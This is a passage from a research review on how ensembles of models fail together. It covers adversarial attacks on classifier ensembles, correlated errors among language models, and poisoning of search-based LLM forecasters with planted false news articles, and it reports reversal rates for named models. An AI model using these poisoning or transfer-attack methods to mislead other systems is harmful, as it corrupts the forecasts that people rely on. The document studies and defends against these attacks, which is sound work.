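They also broke a combination whose members each learned a different yes-or-no division of the classes. Each class corresponded to a particular pattern of answers, as in an error-correcting code. The combination's reported accuracy was 57% when pixels could change by up to 3.1%, but their attack reduced it to below 5%. The software that merged the members' answers computed logarithms in a numerically unstable way, which spoiled the gradients that attackers follow. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a model look robust because the search for adversarial examples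 fails even though they exist. There was a clue here too, since the combination had seemed to keep nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by half its range, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

### Misaligning the gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, work on the gradients directly. Their gradient alignment loss takes the cosine between the loss gradients of every pair of members a and b and combines them:

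GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇Lₐ, ∇L_b))

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and the exponential gives the most weight to the pair whose gradients agree most. The full training loss is the members' average loss plus 0.5 times GAL. Kariyappa and Qureshi had to replace the ReLU, a standard component of the networks, because it sets so many gradient entries to zero that the method has little to train on.

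The tests used only transferred attacks. The attacker knew the architectures and the training data, and built the attack on five surrogate models of her own. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a momentum attack, with pixel changes of up to 3% or 9%. The mixed combination contained two ResNets of different depths and three simpler convolutional networks. In ensemble adversarial training, the training data also includes adversarial examples built on a separate, fixed model.

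| Training | Five ResNet-20s, 3% | Five ResNet-20s, 9% | Mixed, 3% | Mixed, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Diversity training | 50.0% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 7.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 66.5% | 30.5% | 66.9% | 27.9% |
| Both | 74.1% | 47.4% | 69.2% | 39.7% |

Mixing these architectures gave almost no protection by itself against an attacker whose surrogates had the same mixture. Diversity training helped a lot against small changes, but most of the gain disappeared when the attacker made changes three times as large. That fits the calculation above, in which an attacker facing five unrelated gradients needs a change only about 2.2 times as large. Training on adversarial examples helped more than diversity training in every column, and the two together did best.

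Adam and Speciel object that a penalty on pairwise cosines requires less difference between members as more are added. The lowest possible average cosine for n members is −1/(n − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, and the average for independently trained networks is already near zero. They propose instead measuring the share of directions in which changing the input would lower every member's confidence in the right answer. For five members with unrelated gradients, this share is 1/32. In their tests on small greyscale images, combinations with a lower share tended to resist attacks better, although the stronger attacks still often succeeded when larger changes were allowed. A random change would rarely harm all five members, but an attacker calculates the change instead of choosing it at random. They also warn against using this measure to compare unlike combinations, because three copies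 of one well-defended network score worse than three ordinary networks but may be harder to fool.

### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how often attacks transferred between the members of combinations trained by these two methods. Successful attacks carried over 60% to 70% of the time between members trained with Pang and colleagues' regularizer, and more than 80% of the time between two of the three members trained with gradient alignment. Neither method had removed the shared weaknesses it was meant to.

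DVERGE looks for those weaknesses directly. It slightly alters a picture of, say, a ship until one member's internal layers respond as they would to a dog, though the picture still looks like a ship to a person. It then trains the other members to label the picture "ship", so they learn not to rely on the same patterns. The method repeats this for each member. After this training, only 3% to 6% of successful attacks transferred between members. Each member may keep its own weaknesses, which helps preserve its accuracy on normal images but leaves it exposed to an attacker who can inspect it.

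*TRS* (2021) explains why low cosines are not enough. Two classifiers can have unrelated gradients at nearly every image while their class boundaries run close together, so the same change to an image crosses both. *TRS* proves an upper limit on the probability that an attack fools both members. This limit falls as the gradients become less alike, but also as they become shorter and change more slowly from one input to the next (smoothness). The cosine c enters the limit through √((1 + c)/2), the same factor as in the two-member calculation above.

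The TRS method therefore penalises both the absolute value of the cosine and the longest gradient it can find near each training image. The table gives the accuracy of combinations on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has full access to every member. The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the 50-step attack is projected gradient descent.

| Training | One step, 2% change | 50 steps, 1% change | 50 steps, 2% change |
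|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues' regularizer | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient alignment loss | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Cosine penalty alone | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine penalty alone gave 56.1% accuracy against an attack that takes one large step, but 0% against one that takes many small steps, even when the total change was half as large. The penalty had rearranged the gradients at the training images, and a one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image. An attack that takes many steps moves away from that image and soon finds a direction that works. TRS did much better against the 50-step attacks, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% under the stronger version of the elastic-net attack, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel.

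### Is protection against transfer enough?

Yang and colleagues think a combination can be useful despite low white-box accuracy, because many attackers cannot inspect the members, and a combination can resist transferred attacks even when each member is easy to fool. The DVERGE tests support this for attackers with ordinary surrogates. The combination counted as correct on an image only if it correctly classified all 30 altered versions, which were built on three separate sets of surrogates. DVERGE outperformed the earlier methods and improved as the number of members rose from three to five and eight, but it was still weak against large changes to the images.

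An attacker can also train a surrogate on the defense's own answers, so that it imitates the defense, instead of using an ordinary surrogate. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defenses against this kind of attack, with the defended models kept secret from the attacker. Pang and colleagues' combination did slightly worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10, and about as well on a dataset of clothing images. The error-correcting combination was also worse than no defense on CIFAR-10, except against an attacker with only 1% of the training data.

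That study did not include gradient alignment or DVERGE, so the argument for defending only against transfer remains plausible for DVERGE but not for diversity training in general. The argument also depends on secrecy, because DVERGE's low transfer rates would still help against an attacker who could inspect one member, but much less against one who could inspect them all.

### Members that are each hard to fool

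The alternative is to train every member on attacks against itself, which is called adversarial training, and then add diversity. Pang and colleagues reported that their regularizer raised the accuracy of such a combination from 32.8% to 36.2% under projected gradient descent, but they used the same ten-step test that had given them misleading results before. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. Often the attack used during training was too weak, so the model never learned to resist stronger ones.

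When Yang and colleagues added adversarial training to DVERGE, the combination was more accurate on normal images and more robust to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less robust to large white-box changes. Their explanation is that a network has limited capacity, so learning patterns the other members don't use leaves less capacity for patterns that are hard to disturb.

*Learning from Peers* (2025), which proposes a way for members to learn from one another during adversarial training, describes the field's two main aims as more varied outputs and less transfer of attacks between members. It lists LAFED among the later methods, which uses information about the members' weaknesses to make their internal representations less alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that other recent work trains against attacks from public models, as Sitawarin and colleagues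 did, or saves computation by training on faster but weaker attacks. Training on weaker attacks risks the failure that Tramèr and colleagues described.

Testing has improved more clearly than the defenses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, now a common benchmark, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and automatically checks whether they have converged. One of the four needs no gradients, so gradient masking is less likely to make it fail. Such a test would probably have exposed the ten-step problem in 2019. But AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for a particular defense.

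Defenses that score well on such tests now tend to withstand stronger attacks too. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) applied up to 17 attacks to the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models, nearly all of which rely on adversarial training. Their measured accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than under AutoAttack, whereas Pang and colleagues' combination lost all 48 points.

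Varying the training attacks also helps, within limits. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested individual detectors of faked images and video, and found that training on several kinds of attack and several surrogates improved resistance to transferred attacks. Leaving out any one kind of attack made the detectors easier to fool in every setting tested. The gains were uneven, and variety could not fully make up for differences between training and test data.

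As with PubDef, the website could use these methods only on models it trains itself. The evidence favours making each model hard to fool on its own before trying to make their weaknesses differ, then testing the whole combination with attacks built on privately trained copies as well as on the original open models. All the tests of diversity training above used image classifiers, so it is uncertain how much it would help models that forecast numbers or read news.

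## How far models trained on similar data fail together

The website rents its five models, so it can't train them to have different weaknesses. It has to choose among existing models, most of which learned from largely the same public text. Several recent studies measure how often such models fail together when nobody is attacking them.

### What a shared error does to an average

Suppose that *n* forecasts are right on average, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and each covariance equals rσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average forecast:

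(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors are unrelated, this is σ²/n, so the average of five forecasts has a fifth of the error variance of one. If r is 1, averaging gains nothing. The effective number of members is the number of unrelated forecasts whose average would be equally good:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

However many members the site adds, this number cannot rise above 1/r.

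| Error correlation | 5 members | 15 members | 30 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, adding a sixth model of the same kind would raise the effective number only from 1.47 to 1.50. The formula also ignores any bias the models share. If all five forecasts are ten points too high on average, so is their mean, whatever the correlation.

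The identity that explained why varied surrogates help an attacker applies to the members too. It needs no assumption about correlation and holds on every single question. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ with mean p̄, and an outcome y,

(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) · Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²

The subtracted term is the members' disagreement, the variance of their forecasts around the mean. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity for neural networks in 1994. The table applies it to the attack that moved the site's average from 0.39 to 0.61, assuming the bank leaves its rate unchanged.

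| | Members' average squared error | Disagreement | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.1685 | 0.0164 | 0.1521 |
| After the attack | 0.3922 | 0.0201 | 0.3721 |

The attack more than doubled the models' errors and moved all five forecasts in the same direction, so their disagreement hardly changed. Averaging the forecasts therefore removed almost none of the added error.

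Models can disagree very little even without an attack. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models forecast 104 football matches, with Brier scores between 0.506 and 0.546. Averaging their forecasts beat the typical model by only 0.0047, which by the identity is also the size of their disagreement. The models' probabilities had a mean correlation of 0.943. Good forecasters should agree about which team is stronger, so this similarity is not a fault in itself, but it means averaging can improve the forecasts only slightly.

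### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of language models, uses answers to multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it examines only the questions both got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
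|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than chance would predict. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face; HELM had no information on architecture. Accuracy mattered at least as much on HELM, where agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, even after allowing for the developer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

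The chance figures assume that models that err are equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is rarely true of a well-written test. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 75% of the models that err pick one of them, while 12.5% pick each of the other two. Two models that err independently would then pick the same wrong option 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM result. Accurate models may also look alike because the questions they still miss are the hardest or most misleading.

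Tieman and Markou (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were, then calculated how often the pair would fail together if their errors were independent. Pairs still shared wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted. Part of the excess probably comes from both models missing the same hard questions, because the measure does not separate that from choosing the same wrong option.

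They also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They gave the models 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program. Two texts share patterns if they compress much better together than separately. To remove similarities that come only from using the same characters, they repeated the comparison with each text's bytes shuffled. Shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity in the responses' meaning was almost useless for predicting shared failure. The website could run the compression test on rented models without seeing their internals, but Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way improves a combination.

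When models choose the same wrong option, the reason makes little difference to someone relying on their vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The weaker models probably account for some of the vote's shortfall, since their votes counted as much as the best model's.

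*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI-written software, describes a similar limit for code. Combining programs from different models improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The review treats models coming from different vendors as only weak evidence that their errors are independent.

### A correlation that the outcome creates

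Unlike multiple-choice tests, which have fixed answers, the website's forecasts are about events that have not happened yet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The errors of two models had a mean correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some added noise.

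The measure would give a high correlation even for forecasters with nothing in common. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions and independently write down random probabilities with a variance of 0.05. If 40% of the questions resolve yes, the outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both people's errors contain the same outcome, so the errors have a covariance of 0.24, and each has a variance of 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29. Their correlation is 0.24/0.29 = 0.83, higher than Spiro's figure.

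The effective number of members is still correct for the Brier score. If the random forecasts average 0.4, combining very many of them lowers the expected score only from 0.29 to 0.24, because averaging cannot remove the uncertainty about the event itself. But such a high correlation does not show that the models share mistakes a better forecaster would have avoided. Spiro also notes, using figures from another study, that correlations between human forecasters usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3. That comparison would be fair only if both sets of numbers came from the same measure and the same kind of question.

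Measuring the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove the problem. Within each group, every forecast has the same number subtracted from it, so the outcome can no longer create a correlation. Some correlation would remain because the models' forecasts draw on many of the same true facts, but independent random forecasts would correctly score zero.

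In Spiro's data, all three models overestimated the chance that the answer was yes, GPT-4o by 11.8 percentage points, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. Their average was about 11 points too high even without an attacker, and neither a mean nor a median would correct this shared bias. Spiro suggests that models absorb such biases from human writing, but the evidence is thin because it rests on a similarity between human and model biases across only five topics.

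### Estimates with a known answer

A cleaner test of shared mistakes uses Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

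| Source of the answers | Error correlation | Independent answers that 30 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.906 | 1.10 |
| Different models | 0.591 | 1.65 |

Subtracting the same true value from every model's answer could also inflate these correlations. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as forecasters with little information would if they guessed near a middle value. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore removed the linear trend between error and true value. The models' average errors on each problem still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Mistakes in the test's answer key did not explain much of the remaining correlation, but the researchers could not determine whether the models had learned the same false facts or the problems themselves were misleading.

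Changing the combination rule does not help with errors that every model shares. If a problem leads every model to answer ten times too high, the mean, median and trimmed mean of their answers are too. Discussion did not help either. When copies of one model read each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but their shared error stayed almost the same.

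A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average for teams that each used only one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model. These were small models that answered without extended reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Which members add most

When a few members are much better than the rest, leaving out the others can improve the result. When members are about equally accurate, the identity implies that those that disagree most with the others are more useful. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if errors were independent, the best choice of k members would be the k most accurate. Because errors are not independent, a varied set of weaker models can do better. A survey of forecasting systems, *LLM-based Agents for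 Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), makes the same point and adds that a learned rule can exploit the disagreement.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of AI models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. They used four off-the-shelf models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a fifth that they made by training the open model gpt-oss-120b to forecast. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination used two forecasts from the model they had trained and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

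To measure how much each model contributed, they removed it and looked for the best team among the rest. The scores below use a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100.

| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Trained version of gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The researchers also chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Aitchison and colleagues consider the models' ranking more reliable than the exact numbers.

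The result is useful for accuracy but could mislead a website worried about the trader. The trained model's forecasts differed from the others', but anyone can download the open model it was built from. An attacker could practise on that open model and would have good reason to expect her attack to work on the trained model too, to which the site gives two fifths of the weight.

### Disease forecasts from the same figures

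Forecasts from many different teams can still have similar errors. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined COVID-19 forecasts from dozens of research teams. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compared the errors of a selection of the models that predicted weekly cases. The average correlation between two models was about 0.60. After the researchers sorted the models into three groups, the average within groups was 0.82, and many pairs were above 0.95. They attribute this similarity to the small number of methods in use and to the teams' reliance on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

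Unexpected turns in the epidemic would have raised these correlations, as shared outcomes did in Spiro's study. But they would have affected all the models, and correlations between the groups were much weaker or even negative. Some of that difference may come from comparing different pairs over different periods, but near-identical errors within a group are hard to explain unless the models work in much the same way.

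The combined forecast was barely better than the best single model. The combined forecast's error was 66% of that of a baseline that repeats the latest observation, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median model.

Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much independent errors would have helped. They assume 28 weak models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, and divide by 28 to get 3%. Averaging independent errors divides their variance by 28, but divides their typical size only by √28, or about 5.3, so the correct figure is 18%. With a correlation of 0.60 and the actual median model's error of 0.87 times the baseline's, the formula for correlated errors gives 0.87 × √(17.2/28) = 0.68, close to the combination's actual 0.66. This comparison is only rough, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths.

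Different kinds of model can also make similar errors when they are trained on the same data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds on one set of California house prices. The errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, and the correlations among three flexible methods, two of them built from decision trees, were above 0.7. They then trained eight copies of one method, each without one of the eight inputs. The copies' errors still had moderate to strong correlations, especially when the missing input carried little information. Giving each model in a combination a slightly different dataset may therefore change very little if every dataset keeps the most informative inputs.

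### Algorithmic monoculture

When many organisations rely on the same model, its mistakes affect all of them at once. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting one crop variety in every field. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that monoculture can leave everyone worse off, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each organisation would otherwise use.

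Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring, with every firm offering the same job and inviting its top quarter of applicants to an interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms shared one model, 75% would get none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so a shared rejection is not necessarily a mistake.

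In the simulation, the quality of hires was lowest when all firms used the same model and highest when each used the latest model from a different developer, even though the latest models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did. However, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they preferred when all firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose between them.

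Monoculture also makes an attack more profitable. If the trader finds an input that shifts a popular model's forecast, she may be able to use it against every website that relies on that model. Human forecasters might not share the models' errors, unless they copy the models. Spiro compared Metaculus users' forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT appeared and found no clear sign that the forecasts had shifted towards the models' errors. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and Metaculus users are more skilled than most people who consult a chatbot.

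### Ordinary errors and attacks

The formula for correlated errors has the same form as the earlier one for an attack on an average. But the correlation r measures how similar the members' errors are on ordinary questions, while the cosine c measures how similarly the members respond to a small change in their inputs, so one can be high while the other is low.

The two simple electricity models, which disagree only about the third input, can make similar forecasts on ordinary data and still respond differently to an attack. Suppose that in ordinary data the third input never changes and the other two vary independently by equal amounts. The two forecasts then have a correlation of 0.96, so the models look almost interchangeable. But an attacker can change the third input, and an attack built on model A that does so loses most of its effect on model B.

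Models that usually make unrelated errors because they use different methods can still fail together if they share a data source. For example, if two forecasting models rely on readings from the same electricity meter, anyone who tampers with the meter changes both forecasts.

Some theory connects agreement between classifiers to shared weaknesses. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) considers data that a smooth function produces from random numbers. If two classifiers rarely disagree on such data, then for most inputs there is a small change that fools both. The proof shows that this change exists, but an attacker with access to only one of the classifiers might not find it.

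Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how often attacks on one model also fooled another, using 69 image classifiers of similar accuracy. Pairs that shared more attacks also tended to misclassify the same ordinary images, and they gained less from being combined. The correlation between attack transfer and the gain from combining was −0.32, so transfer accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in that gain. The next table shows typical transfer rates for networks that differ in various ways, calculated from the logarithms in the paper.

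| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S, a small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | 69% | 67% |
| Training settings, such as learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as how images are altered | 26% | 31% |

For all 69 architectures, the typical rate was about 15%. Variety mattered much less for ordinary accuracy. Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 networks into ten groups by how readily attacks transferred between them. Combining five networks from one group reduced error to 12.6% below their individual average, compared with 14.1% for five from different groups and 14.0% for five chosen at random. A comparison of ordinary accuracy alone would therefore give little reason to prefer any particular five, even though architecture can greatly affect how readily attacks transfer.

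A single similarity score also cannot capture the difference between how well attacks transfer from model A to model B and how well they transfer from B to A, a problem that *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses. Similarity of internal representations has not proved a dependable substitute either. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) used it to predict the success of some transferred attacks on convolutional networks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied a lot between subsets of their data.

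*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness as the smallest number of altered inputs that together fool a chosen share of a pool of models. If no single altered image fools all five models in a pool, but one fools three and another fools the remaining two, the number for the whole pool is two. A combination of models is more exposed than this number may suggest, because all its members receive the same input. One image that fools three of the five is enough to decide a majority vote.

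The researchers trained three pools of classifiers to read handwritten digits. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting values. Those in the second also differed in their training, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third pool needed the most distinct attacks, though its members were also slightly more accurate.

They then took 20 networks from the varied pool and trained them further on 240,000 images that one other network had labelled. Fooling 85% of the pool now took noticeably fewer attacks. Each network on its own was about as hard to fool as before, so testing them one by one would have missed the change. Pools of language models also became easier to attack together after training on another model's outputs, though the size of the effect varied widely.

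## False evidence that every member reads

Unlike the attacks described so far, a false news report can mislead several models at once without exploiting a weakness they share, as long as they use the same source. If the trader publishes a story that the central bank has already agreed on a cut, each of the website's five models that finds the story has a reason to raise its forecast, whatever its architecture or training data.

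### From a search to a forecast

Language models that forecast events usually search the news first, because their training data ends before those events. Lu and Zhang followed a design that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. The model writes five search queries, and a search program returns the 20 articles closest in meaning to the queries and the question. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, keeps up to ten that score at least 4, and summarises them. It then forecasts five times, each time listing reasons for and against, and the system reports the median. All five forecasts rest on the same summaries, so the median can remove a stray answer but not a false claim in the summaries.

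In the two larger systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt, searches are run separately for each forecast. In the AIA Forecaster, each of the ten agents can search up to six times and reads five passages per search. The supervisor can run three more searches, but its forecast replaces the agents' average only when the supervisor is highly confident. In xAI's system, each of the eight forecasts can also draw on up to six searches.

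The trader doesn't need to know anything about the model to take any of these steps. Any useful forecaster should change its forecast when important news arrives, so she only needs to know the question, which the website publishes, and what kind of news would affect the answer.

### The fake polls of August 2026

In August 2026, a fake company called Median Strategies released fake polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. According to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*, several news organisations reported the figures as real. Mayor Karen Bass, who did well in the Los Angeles poll, promoted it on social media.

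When the hoax was exposed, many people assumed the polls were an attempt to manipulate prediction markets. The 21-year-old man behind them called them "a short-term social experiment", denied that he was trying to profit and said he had placed no bets on the races. Two people with knowledge of his trades on Kalshi, a US prediction market, told reporters that the company had found no such bets. A Polymarket employee said the man did not appear to have an account there.

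Kalshi said its markets barely reacted, because traders lose money if they act on bad information. The company has an interest in saying so, but markets do differ from the website in this respect. When a false report moves a market price, a trader who knows better can profit by pushing it back. Nobody has that incentive to correct the website's average, which stays wrong until the models find a denial or the report disappears.

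It is unclear whether any AI forecaster used the polls. But election forecasters look for polls, and once established outlets repeated the figures, even a search limited to those outlets could have returned them.

### From one false article to ten

Lu and Zhang tested three forecasters on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, using an archive of 17.4 million news articles. Two of the forecasters used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The third used Hermes 3, which a different developer built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they added false articles to the archive and let the system search it as usual.

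One article arguing for yes reversed 56% of the first Qwen forecaster's opposing forecasts and raised its average probability by 0.13. Five articles reversed 74% and raised it by 0.22, and ten reversed 89% and raised it by 0.27. Part of this effect occurs because these small models tend to give higher probabilities when they read more news of any kind. Five balanced articles on the same topic reversed 30% of the forecasts, so the false claims in the five articles arguing for yes account for about 44 of the 74 percentage points.

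One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. A prediction market put the chance at 9%, and the forecaster put it at 15%. After reading five false reports of missing reserves and regulatory findings, the forecaster raised its estimate to 95%.

The search found 84% of the false articles. The model rated them more relevant than genuine news, at 5.8 out of 6 compared with 3.4, because each had been written to address the question. This made a stricter relevance filter counterproductive. The second Qwen forecaster kept at most five articles and was instructed to treat speculative reports sceptically. Without an attack, it was more accurate than the first, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.250. Under attack, 3.7 of every 5 articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of every 10 for the first forecaster, and its reversal rate was slightly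 higher, at 77%.

The publisher's name made no difference either. The average shift was 0.21 or 0.22 whether the researchers labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive.

Qwen's false articles also worked on Hermes, which is the most important result for combining models. Five of them reversed 76% of Hermes's opposing forecasts, about the same as for Qwen, although they moved Hermes's probabilities less, by 0.16 on average. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, altered images typically carried over between architectures only about 15% of the time. The two rates measure different things, but the contrast makes sense because a false article does not have to be fitted to a particular model.

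### Newer models from different families

Lu and Zhang's models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might have been harder to mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested current models on 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. They first put one false article at the top of the five passages each model read.

| Model | Reversal rate, stocks | Reversal rate, prediction markets |
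|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | not tested |

On the prediction-market questions, reversal rates differed by at most four percentage points among the four model families but varied much more by subject. The article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on politics and 83% on economic releases, but only 51% on sports. When the article was in the archive but the search missed it, about 5% of opposing forecasts reversed anyway.

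The false article moved 52% of prediction-market forecasts across 0.5, compared with 17% for a genuine article in the same position, so the false claim had an effect beyond that of adding a new document. When models that had searched once explained their stock forecasts in writing, they gave the invented event as a reason 95% of the time and doubted that it was real only 6% of the time.

The models had no way to check events more recent than their training data. When asked about single passages, four of them labeled 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Combining model families does not solve this problem, because no member can check whether a memo reportedly leaked last week exists.

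The effect was weaker for longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, the article reversed 72% of opposing forecasts about the next 7 days and 54% of those about the next 30. This difference does little to protect the website, since the trader can wait until shortly before the central bank's meeting.

### Why thorough searching increases exposure

These rates assume that the model has read the article. In a test on 60 stock questions, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. A single search found it in 17% of runs. At least one of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents found it in 88% of runs. In 90% of runs of xAI's system, at least one of the eight forecasts used a search that found it.

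A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If one search finds the article 17% of the time and ten searches are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 0.84

The real searches were not independent. Ten agents can together make up to 60 searches, and 60 independent searches at this rate would almost never miss the article. The AIA Forecaster still missed it in 12% of runs, presumably because some articles were hard to find with any of the agents' queries.

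For the five simpler systems that search once, whether they found the article depended mainly on the search method. Across all 183 stock questions, four methods found it in 2% to 4% of runs, and the fifth, which combined matching by words with matching by meaning, found it in 15%. Which model made the forecast had no clear effect. In some of these systems the model plays no part in the search, so replacing it with one from another family could not have kept the article out.

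Using eight copies of the article instead of one raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, because paraphrases of one story compete with each other in the same search. Lu and Zhang's results improved steadily with more articles, perhaps because they wrote each one separately instead of paraphrasing the first.

The next table shows how often each system found the article in its own searches and how often its opposing forecasts reversed. The reversal rates cover all runs, including those in which the system did not find the article.

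| Questions | Single search: found | reversed | AIA Forecaster: found | reversed | xAI's system: found | reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% | 33% | 88% | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Sports | 23% | 16% | 88% | 22% | 85% | 26% |
| Politics | 33% | 31% | 98% | 63% | 97% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% | 30% | 89% | 46% | 83% | 57% |

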